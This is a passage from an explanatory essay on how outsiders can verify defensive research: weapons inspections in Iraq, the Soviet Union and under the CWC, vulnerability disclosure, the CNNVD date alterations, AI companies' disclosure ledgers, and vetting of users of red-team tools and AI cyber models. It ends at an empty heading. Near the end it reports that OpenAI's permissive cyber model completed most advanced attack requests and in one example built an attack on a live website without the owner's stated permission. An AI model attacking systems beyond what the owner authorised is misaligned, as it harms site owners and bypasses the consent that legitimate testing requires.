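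The import records forced Iraq's first admission in July, before Kamel left. The UN Security Council's review also attributes that admission to pressure from inspectors who had information about the purchases. Iraq could remove evidence from its own buildings but not from foreign suppliers' files. Kamel's departure, and fear of what he would reveal, then led Iraq to disclose most of the rest.

Inspectors also failed to detect weapons work at two other sites. The Al Dawrah plant was a real vaccine factory, built by a foreign company to protect livestock against foot-and-mouth disease. Inspectors visited from 1991 onwards and saw that it could make biological weapons agents, but judged it legitimate because Iraq had not altered the original design. They took no samples there before 1995, when Iraq admitted that it had made an agent at the plant. The other site was an agricultural research centre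 at Fudaliyah. The 2005 review concludes that nobody can hide an entire programme from comprehensive inspections. That seems fair for a programme as large as Iraq's, but Iraq did hide its brief misuse of a legitimate vaccine factory.

The review also recommends that inspectors arrive soon after a site becomes known, sample its surroundings as well as its equipment, send samples to more than one laboratory, and keep some for better tests in future. It also recommends separating the people who collect facts from those who assess them, which might have prevented one team's view of containment from settling the question. A material balance would be much less useful for small-scale research, which may use only grams of material, and useless at the pump laboratory, because writing an exploit uses no raw material.

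### Western visitors in Soviet laboratories

The Soviet Union admitted inspectors without having lost a war. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a vast biological weapons programme hidden in apparently civilian institutes. Britain and the United States raised this privately with Moscow, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four of the sites, including Pasechnik's old institute and VECTOR, a virology centre in Siberia.

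David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described the visits. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming that quarantine rules applied, and argued with them over access to a chamber for explosive tests. At VECTOR, a member of the technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted this. In Leningrad, the hosts said that test chambers were agricultural equipment and that a sealed milling machine was for grinding salt.

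Each explanation was just about possible on its own. The Leningrad institute was so suspicious because it studied how to produce plague in combination with having machines for grinding material finely and chambers for releasing it into the air. These correspond to successive steps in making a weapon. Pasechnik had also told the visitors what to look for, an advantage that inspectors of an ordinary laboratory would lack.

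Soviet officials made a return visit to American sites in December 1991. Ken Alibek, who took part, later wrote that the visit provided convincing evidence that the United States had no offensive programme, but that officials in Moscow wanted a report saying the opposite. Access to sites does not help much with verification if officials have decided the findings in advance.

In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the BWC. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, first to non-military sites and later to military ones. Western teams visited more Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States, including premises of the drug company Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for visiting military sites. Russia never opened its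 main military biological institutes to these teams, and the visits ended. The Western teams therefore could not check whether the military part of the programme had stopped, although they had seen much of the civilian part.

### Three days in Cuba

The 2002 tour of Cuban institutes had none of these advantages. The group had only three days, and Leitenberg says it could not even begin to compare the sites with the indicator lists. It visited only two of the four institutes that Cuba had declared as having high-containment laboratories, yet it drew conclusions about how Cuba used such laboratories.

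The group did follow up one specific lead. A leaked US Defense Department report had named a new annex at a naval hospital in Havana as a suspected weapons site, so the group asked to go there. The group's list of visits includes an animal-feed factory at that hospital. Animal feed was also the cover story at Al Hakam, but the coincidence means little because most feed factories are legitimate. To find out whether this one was, the visitors would have needed purchase records, samples and much more time.

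If American officials had asked to inspect the hospital, Cuba would probably have demanded a visit to an American military site in return. Leitenberg is sure that the United States would have refused. This helps explain the informal tour, since private visitors had no military sites to offer. They could show that Cuba was willing to allow some access, but they could not test the American accusation.

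### The inspection protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have given the treaty its own inspectors. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, among other things. Inspectors would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. A member that accused another of a violation could have requested a full investigation.

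Leitenberg lists fifteen countries that held and reported on trials of such inspections between 1993 and 2000, from Britain, Brazil and Australia to Iran and Iceland. The hosts generally reported that inspectors could learn enough to compare a site with its declaration while the owners protected their commercial secrets. The trials were useful evidence of the burden on honest laboratories, but much weaker evidence of whether inspectors could catch dishonest ones, because the hosts were cooperating and had no weapons programme to hide. The United States also made some limited visits at home, but did not publish the results.

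In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials gave three main reasons. They said the protocol would not make violations easier to detect, since a government could hide banned work in any of thousands of ordinary facilities. They feared that inspections would reveal the weak points of American biodefence and the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. They also thought the protocol could undermine controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

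The protocol's defenders replied that regular declarations and visits, though never meant to provide certainty, would have made cheating harder and more expensive and given other countries specific questions to ask. In response to concerns about secrecy, they pointed to the trial inspections and to the chemical industry, which already accepted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some also noted that American negotiators had helped weaken the inspection rules that their government now called too weak.

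The experience in Iraq partly supports both sides. Four years of intrusive inspections had missed Al Dawrah, so a visit of a few days would probably have missed it too. But UNSCOM exposed the cover story by comparing Iraq's statements with other records, and the protocol would have given inspectors many more statements to compare. Six weeks later, journalists revealed the three undeclared projects, which suggested another possible motive for the American objection about biodefence. An agency with such projects had reason to fear declarations and visits, whether or not this influenced the decision.

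### Where the talks stand in December 2026

BWC members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events reports that by the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text of its final report, formally or in informal talks. The remaining text includes some of the hardest questions.

Even if every member accepts the text, the BWC will not gain inspectors soon. The main result on verification would be another working group, set up by the treaty's next review conference in 2027. In February there was already clear agreement on creating it, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), but delegates disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted to concentrate on the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while many others wanted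 wider coverage. Delegates also argued over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some said that no effective verification system is voluntary, while others wanted to explore voluntary measures in addition to binding ones.

In August the delegates settled almost all the sub-paragraphs on what the new group might discuss, using wording from the treaty's prohibitions. Only the five-day December session remains. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) expresses doubt that delegates have made enough progress to finish on schedule. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

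### How chemical inspectors check protective research

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) shows that inspectors can check at least some defensive research. It too begins with a purpose test, under which a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Protection against chemical weapons is a permitted purpose, so a military laboratory may make nerve agent to test gas masks.

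The CWC sets its strictest numerical limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have been used as weapons or could easily be, and which have few or no peaceful uses. For permitted purposes, a country may hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. The treaty's Verification Annex also limits where people may make them.

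| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The national limit of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other facility per country | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical, but not protective | Less than 100 g each | No |

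The exemption for ordinary laboratories does not cover protective work. A university chemist may make a few grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research without telling the inspectorate, but a defence laboratory must use a declared facility to make the same amount for testing a mask. The drafters evidently thought defensive research deserved closer attention than medical research.

The annex also restricts equipment. In the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check the vessel sizes with a tape measure, and would be able to see a violation even when the plant was idle.

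Each year the government declares how much of each chemical a facility made, used and stored, and what it plans to make the next year. The treaty's inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then visit to compare the declaration with the records and the stock. At the smaller protective facility they also check that the amounts suit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical to another use. If they find 12 kg where the limit is 10 kg, they can report a breach without knowing why anyone made the extra 2 kg.

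Members must also report to the OPCW every year on their national programmes for protection against chemical weapons. These reports cover more of the research than the production figures do, but they resemble the BWC's declarations in that inspectors do not routinely check them. A laboratory could keep within every limit and still study how an attacker might defeat a gas mask. Under the CWC, inspectors can therefore verify the material used in protective research much better than the research itself.

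### What the chemical inspectors missed

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the treaty, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that it had destroyed them all. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Russia had never declared a Novichok programme. Britain accused Russia of producing and stockpiling small quantities of Novichoks over the previous decade. Russia denies this.

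Routine inspections could hardly have prevented this. Inspectors visited declared sites, and the Novichoks were not then on Schedule 1. Members added several of them only after the attack, in a decision that took effect in June 2020. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent, which the OPCW reported was still not on the list. The general purpose test covered all these chemicals, but they fell outside the limits and routine visits that make the CWC easier to verify.

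The quantities were also tiny by military standards. A 1-tonne limit makes sense for stopping a country from equipping an army, but the Salisbury attackers needed only what fitted into a perfume bottle.

Syria shows what can happen when the first declaration is false. It joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration. Samples from Syria's military research organisation, the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, contained traces of chemicals related to nerve agents. Syria had not declared these chemicals there, and its officials could not explain the traces convincingly. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in March 2017. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW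 estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the chemical programme, several times as many as Syria had declared.

Inspectors detected signs of deception in Syria, as UNSCOM had in Iraq, but this did not stop the attacks. The inspectors depended on the government they were investigating for access and documents, and Russia protected Syria from penalties in the UN Security Council.

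A CWC member that suspects activity at an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors at short notice to any place in another member's territory. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that does so has to reveal some of what it knows, and if the inspectors arrive after a clean-up, the accused country can claim that the inspectors cleared it. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples of the poison but did not request an inspection in Russia. The analysis confirmed which chemical it was, but not who had made it or where.

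## Vulnerability disclosure as evidence of defensive work

Defensive software research should produce results that outsiders can see, even though a software laboratory has no physical materials, such as chemicals, for an inspector to measure. The flaws the laboratory finds should reach the people who can fix them, and the fixes should eventually become public.

### Deadlines for telling the maker and the public

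Many security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the product's maker, allow time for a patch and then publish the details. This keeps the flaw from attackers for a while, and the maker knows it can't ignore the report for ever.

The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Trail of Bits, a security company, sets out a common disclosure timeline, similar to that of Google's Project Zero team. The maker of the flawed product has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, Trail of Bits publishes the details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. A flaw reported on 1 March and patched on 20 April would become public on 20 May. Without a patch, the 90-day deadline would fall on 30 May.

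Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also sets a 90-day limit. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the limit falls to 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims for seven days. It may grant extensions and reserves the right to change deadlines in "extenuating circumstances". OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default, because more complex flaws may take longer to fix. That is considerate to software makers, but it gives outsiders no date after which they could call a disclosure overdue.

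### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

Intelligence agencies have a reason to keep flaws secret, because they can use them to spy. In the United States, agencies weigh this against the public's safety in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The charter that the White House published in November 2017 sets out roughly these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet publicly known, submits it to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA), and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
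2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day. Those with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts discuss the case and look for a consensus.
4. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies makes the decision, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the maker within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at the case again every year.

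The board includes the Commerce Department as well as the CIA, so at least some of its members have little interest in spying. But under the charter, agreements with private sellers or foreign partners can limit what the government discloses. An agency that buys an exploit on condition of secrecy may therefore be unable to report the flaw.

In fiscal 2023 the agencies disclosed 39 flaws through this process, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so the government had presumably withheld those 10 for a time. The number that makers later patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it.

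Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that these were the government's first specific figures on the process, and that they leave out how many flaws it kept secret. Without that number, the 39 disclosures show very little about the balance between defence and offence. They would be about 91% of the total if the agencies kept four flaws that year, but only about 9% if they kept 390. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it gave no totals and did not say how long it had used any of them before disclosing them.

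The time between finding a flaw and disclosing it matters. The NSA found a flaw in the file-sharing code of Microsoft Windows and wrote an exploit for it, called EternalBlue. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that the exploit had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including computers in British hospitals.

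Microsoft blamed governments for stockpiling such flaws. Defenders of the NSA could reply that it did warn the company, and that the victims had two months to install the patch. A yearly count of disclosures could still mislead an outsider trying to verify a pledge, because it would have recorded EternalBlue as a flaw that the government reported to the maker. A useful count would also show how long the agency had known about each flaw before disclosing it.

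### Late entries in a Chinese database

Outsiders can sometimes find signs of offensive use without inside access. Recorded Future, an American company that sells information about cyber threats, did so using two public lists of software flaws, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and its Chinese counterpart, the CNNVD.

Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, from 2017, covers 17,940 flaws that became public over two years and appeared in both the American vulnerability database (NVD) and the Chinese one (CNNVD). The CNNVD was usually quicker, listing a flaw 13 days after public disclosure on average, compared with 33 for the NVD. The analysts looked for exceptions, defined as flaws that the NVD listed within six days but the CNNVD took more than 28 days to list. They found 268, or 1.5% of the total.

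One was a flaw in Microsoft Office that appeared in the CNNVD 57 days late. During that time, a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it against financial analysts in Russia and Central Asia. The longest delay, 236 days, concerned software on Android phones that secretly sent users' messages and contacts to servers in China. In one batch of flaws that Cisco had announced on the same day, the CNNVD listed the minor ones after 42 days and the more serious ones after 148.

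China's national vulnerability database, the CNNVD, shares a floor and telephone numbers with an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry probably checked whether serious flaws were useful for spying before the database published them.

Some of the statistics support this less well than they seem to. Serious flaws made up 43% of the exceptions but only about a third of all flaws. The exceptions were all flaws that the NVD listed within six days, and the NVD lists serious flaws faster than minor ones, so the sample would contain a larger share of serious flaws whatever the Chinese database did.

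The analysts also checked 32 flaws exploited by malware that they linked to Chinese state hackers, and found that the NVD had listed 31 of them (97%) before the CNNVD did. For comparison, they checked 13 flaws exploited by the Equation Group, a hacking group associated with the NSA. The NVD had listed 11 of those first (85%), although the ministry had no obvious reason to protect American operations. The CNNVD had listed 30 of the 32 Chinese-linked flaws within six days, fast by its own standards. The simpler explanation for both results is that the NVD is very quick to list the kind of flaw that state hackers use.

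Ordinary differences in procedure can also produce delays. *A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 500,000 records from American, Japanese and Chinese databases and links differences in timing to how each database checks and processes entries. It covers a different Chinese database from the one Recorded Future studied, so it doesn't directly contradict Recorded Future's findings. The batches are the hardest to explain by procedure, because the flaws in each came from the same company on the same day, but Recorded Future's analysts describe only three batches.

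Better evidence came in February 2018, when the analysts looked again. The CNNVD had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 exceptions, according to Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*. The new dates were 57 days earlier on average, which removed the delays. The analysts then identified 75 more exceptions from the two months before their first report came out, and found that 72 of those had new dates too. They had not published the full list of 268, so whoever changed the dates must have searched for long delays in much the same way. The analysts also checked some of the other flaws and found no altered dates.

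Recorded Future sees no logical explanation except an attempt to hide the ministry's review, but there is at least one other. The database's staff may have been embarrassed by the report and changed their slowest entries to match the American dates, though no spy had used the flaws. Even so, they replaced the real publication dates with false ones. There is therefore strong evidence that someone falsified the record, but weaker evidence about why the entries were late in the first place.

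The analysts could detect this because a second database covered the same flaws and because they had kept screenshots of the old pages. Their method works only for flaws that someone else has already made public. It could not have found EternalBlue while only the NSA knew about the flaw.

### What Anthropic has published about its models' findings

AI companies now find many more software flaws than they used to. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. The table compares the November figures with those that Anthropic gave in May.

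| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |

By November the maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported. Outsiders can check many of the patches because the changes are visible in the code and many of the flaws have public catalogue numbers. A maintainer can also confirm when a report arrived.

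The other figures depend more on Anthropic. It hired the six firms that review the findings, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review, so some of those may be false alarms. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms gave 170 the same rating.

The November figures also show how many unreported flaws an honest defender may hold. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 after a firm's review. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many real flaws because it lacks the capacity. To outsiders, such a backlog looks much like a stockpile. One difference is that Anthropic publishes figures from which readers can estimate the backlog's size, while the US government publishes no such figures for the flaws it keeps.

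Garrity tested this record from outside Anthropic in June and found, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. The list also left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only one with a catalogue number in Anthropic's first announcement of the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could repeat these checks. The November dashboard includes the FreeBSD flaw.

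Garrity also noticed that some patches came out before Anthropic reported the flaws, perhaps because someone else had found them first. If so, keeping a flaw secret protects users only until the next person finds it.

The dashboard covers only Anthropic's own programme. The companies that use its restricted model in Project Glasswing find flaws too, and until May they had to keep their findings inside the project. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then allowed them to share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public. The companies decide whether to share, so an outsider still cannot work out how many flaws the model has found in total.

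### Sealed records of flaws not yet public

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, 7,349 in all by 2 November. Until a flaw can safely become public, its entry contains little more than a date and a cryptographic hash, a string of characters calculated from a document. The standard method Anthropic uses, SHA-3-512, produces 128 characters however long the document is. Changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find a second document that gives the same string.

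Suppose the imaginary pump laboratory finds a flaw in March. It writes a full report but publishes only the report's hash. In June, after the manufacturer has released a patch, the laboratory publishes the report. Anyone can then calculate the report's hash and compare it with the one from March. If they match, the laboratory had written exactly this report by March.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each sealed document includes the program, the flaw's location, the time of discovery, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce the flaw. The document also includes a second hash, of the file that demonstrates the flaw. If a file used in a later attack had the same hash, investigators would know it was identical to Anthropic's. An attacker could avoid a match by changing a single character of the file.

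A vulnerability disclosure is useful evidence against a company that later denies having known about the flaw, but it is much weaker evidence that the company behaved well.

A hash shows that the laboratory knew of the flaw by a certain date, but not when it found the flaw. The pump laboratory could use a flaw for two years, seal a report in March and appear to have acted promptly. The discovery time given in the report doesn't help much, because the laboratory wrote it.

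The published date may also be unreliable. In May, Anthropic wrote that the hashes let people prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". In the November version, it explains that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants a reliable date needs an independent copy of the page, as Recorded Future had for the Chinese database.

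The ledger also can't show that it is complete. More than 30,000 of the suspected flaws had no entry in November. Many of those are probably false alarms or duplicates, but Anthropic could leave out a flaw it wanted to keep. A hash can't show who read the report or whether anyone used the flaw before publication, either.

Some entries will never be opened. Anthropic can withdraw an entry, for example because the flaw was a duplicate, leaving only the hash and the date. It promises never to remove a hash, so readers can at least count the withdrawals. Anthropic also publicly lowered three of its totals between October and November, after finding that many reports were duplicates. Its willingness to do so is a reason to trust it a little more, though readers could not have found most of those duplicates themselves.

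### When the defender keeps the weakness secret

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a maker can fix the flaw, after which secrecy is no longer necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. That assumption fails here because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching one program can't fix them. Users have to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

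The two companies said they had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and were withholding their methods and "exact discovery timelines". They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private conversations with the government had begun in the summer, and Google took part to a lesser extent.

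Several news reports say the NSA responded by asking for a pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* account in which the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. A day later, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic as early as October. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

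Officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. The Reuters sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for people who do such work, and a rule that would let it see any significant finding first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. According to EconoTimes (*Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances*, 2026), Goldwasser did not think the findings showed today's encryption to be failing, but wanted organisations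 to prepare faster.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser to defend testing their models, although both had reportedly paused this line of research by then. Goldwasser's argument is persuasive about research in general, but it is less helpful in deciding when to publish a particular attack. Even people who want more research may agree that the details should wait until banks and hospitals have changed their systems.

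Outsiders can confirm some of the companies' account. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, also confirmed that he had been briefed and called the matter urgent. Their statements are useful evidence that a finding exists, but neither man has published anything that an independent cryptographer could examine.

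Outsiders can also watch what the companies and the NSA do. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and some of that change will be visible in how their websites encrypt traffic. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move for systems that protect national security. Every organisation that follows this advice becomes harder to spy on through these weaknesses, so the warning is some evidence of a defensive purpose. But it came months after the companies first spoke to the agency, and foreign targets that are slow to move will remain exposed.

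As long as the companies withhold the dates, outsiders can't check their claim to have reported the weaknesses promptly. Publishing a hash of the findings would have let the companies prove later what they knew by December without helping an attacker, but the joint statement doesn't include one. Even a hash would not have shown when they first knew about the weaknesses.

Another problem is that the recipient of a disclosure may use the flaw to attack. The pump laboratory reports flaws to the manufacturer, whose main interest is in fixing them. The NSA protects American government systems, but it is also the country's main code-breaking agency. Anthropic and OpenAI could have acted in good faith and still given it a new means of attack. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the NSA is using it.

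## Attack-testing tools and the vetting of their users

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It uses much the same techniques as a criminal, such as stealing passwords and moving from one computer to the next. Companies often don't tell their own security staff about a test, to see whether they notice it, so even a professional watching the attack can't tell from the technique that it is legitimate.

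### How a red team shows that it had permission

Suppose a waterworks hires the imaginary pump laboratory to attack its network. Before the test, the two sign an agreement that lists the systems the testers may attack, the ones they must leave alone, the dates, and whom to call if a pump stops. During the test, the laboratory logs each command and the computer it came from, so the waterworks can tell the testers' actions from those of a real intruder who breaks in the same week. Afterwards, the laboratory removes its tools and reports the weaknesses it found to the waterworks.

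An outsider can check most of this without knowing anyone's motives, because someone other than the attacker signed the key document. The waterworks can confirm its signature, and the logs should contain only targets on the list. Legality also depends on permission. The main US computer crime statute punishes access "without authorization", so a command that was legal under the agreement can be a crime after the agreement expires.

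Permission to run a test is valid only if the person giving it has the authority to do so. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them and given them a letter confirming this, but the sheriff objected that the county owned the building and had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

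Owners can also give permission in advance to people they have never met. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells researchers in *Vulnerability Reporting* to go only as far as needed to demonstrate a flaw, to stop if they come across users' data, and to report the flaw within 72 hours. Good logs would show whether a researcher had followed these rules.

### Cobalt Strike in the wrong hands

Cobalt Strike is one of the best-known red-team tools. A tester uses it to plant a small program on a target's computer and control that program from a server elsewhere. The American company Fortra sells Cobalt Strike and screens buyers.

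Criminals obtained it anyway, many through pirated copies, often of older versions. Microsoft linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Criminals also found a way round the screening. Leaked messages from the Conti ransomware gang, which the journalist Brian Krebs described in 2022, mention paying a legitimate company to buy a licence in secret. In such a case, the seller could vet the buyer correctly without detecting the real user.

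On 31 March 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an association through which healthcare organisations share security information, obtained a federal court order in New York. The order allowed them to have internet providers disconnect servers running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's attack-testing tool. Part of their case rested on copyright, and for that part they did not have to prove what the users intended, because an unlicensed copy infringes copyright whatever its purpose.

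Police joined the effort in June 2024, when Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of the addresses (86%) were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80% over two years.

That is a large effect, but the figure comes from the seller and covers only detected copies. Some attackers had also changed tools. Microsoft reported in 2022 that several groups were using Sliver, a free alternative. The campaign probably made Cobalt Strike much harder to abuse, but the figures don't show whether it reduced the number of attacks.

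Cobalt Strike worked the same way for criminals as for customers. Fortra's screening and its lawsuit are good evidence of what the company wanted, and if it had pledged that its own purpose was only defensive, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that it kept the pledge. But a hospital could not have used that evidence to judge whether someone would attack it with Cobalt Strike. If Fortra had instead pledged a result, such as that only defenders would have the tool, it would have broken the pledge despite being sincere.

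### The theft from FireEye

Vetting customers doesn't help if someone steals the tools from their maker. In December 2020 FireEye, an American company that investigates break-ins, disclosed that hackers had stolen its red team's tools. The tools ranged from simple scripts to whole systems comparable to Cobalt Strike. The theft was part of a wider spying campaign that the US government later blamed on Russia's foreign intelligence service.

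FireEye said that none of the stolen tools used a zero-day. It published more than 300 rules for detecting the tools and a list of 16 known flaws that organisations should patch first. At that point, it had seen no sign that anyone had used the tools.

FireEye's disclosure came far sooner than the NSA's warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue. It also made the tools less useful to FireEye, because the rules would detect its own testers as well as the thieves. A company's willingness to spoil its own tools is better evidence of defensive purpose than a statement of its intentions, but outsiders saw this evidence only because the tools were stolen.

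### Who may use the most capable AI models

An AI company has more control than Fortra did because its model runs on its own servers. It can watch what customers ask for and cut them off, and customers have no copy to pirate. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this control to offer trusted access, giving a powerful cyber model only to users whose identity and stated defensive purpose they have checked.

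*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with 12 American technology and financial companies, then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. The total is roughly 213, which is consistent with the figure of more than 200 companies and governments in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

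OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and accepts both individuals and organisations. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels the programme has had since August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders a general model with fewer blocks, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for work such as writing exploits.

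| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organisations that Anthropic selects, partly in consultation with the US government | People and organisations that pass OpenAI's checks, with separate approval for Red |
| What users promise | To use the model for defensive cybersecurity | To work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test |
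| What the company records | For Fable 5, the public version of the model, 30 days of customer data | Signs of misuse, with possible limits for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't keep |
| What it enforces | Removal from the programme | Blocks on some requests, security keys for individual users, loss of access |
| What outsiders can see | The first partners' names and whatever members publish | The rules, OpenAI's test results and some partners' names |

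OpenAI vets users partly because individual requests reveal little about intent. It acknowledges in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from someone who wants to patch them or someone who wants to exploit them. It may also restrict customers whose requests it doesn't store, or who reach the model through another company's platform, because it knows less about the user and the purpose.

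A lot therefore depends on the approval. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to Red users, completed 95.0%.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example from an earlier pair of models, in which a user asks them to test an exploit on a live website. The model for ordinary vetted defenders offers only to help check systems that the user's organisation owns, while the more permissive model builds the attack. The printed request doesn't mention who owns the site. The more permissive model acted on OpenAI's approval of the user, but a red team would have needed the owner's signed permission first.

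### Researchers who lost their access

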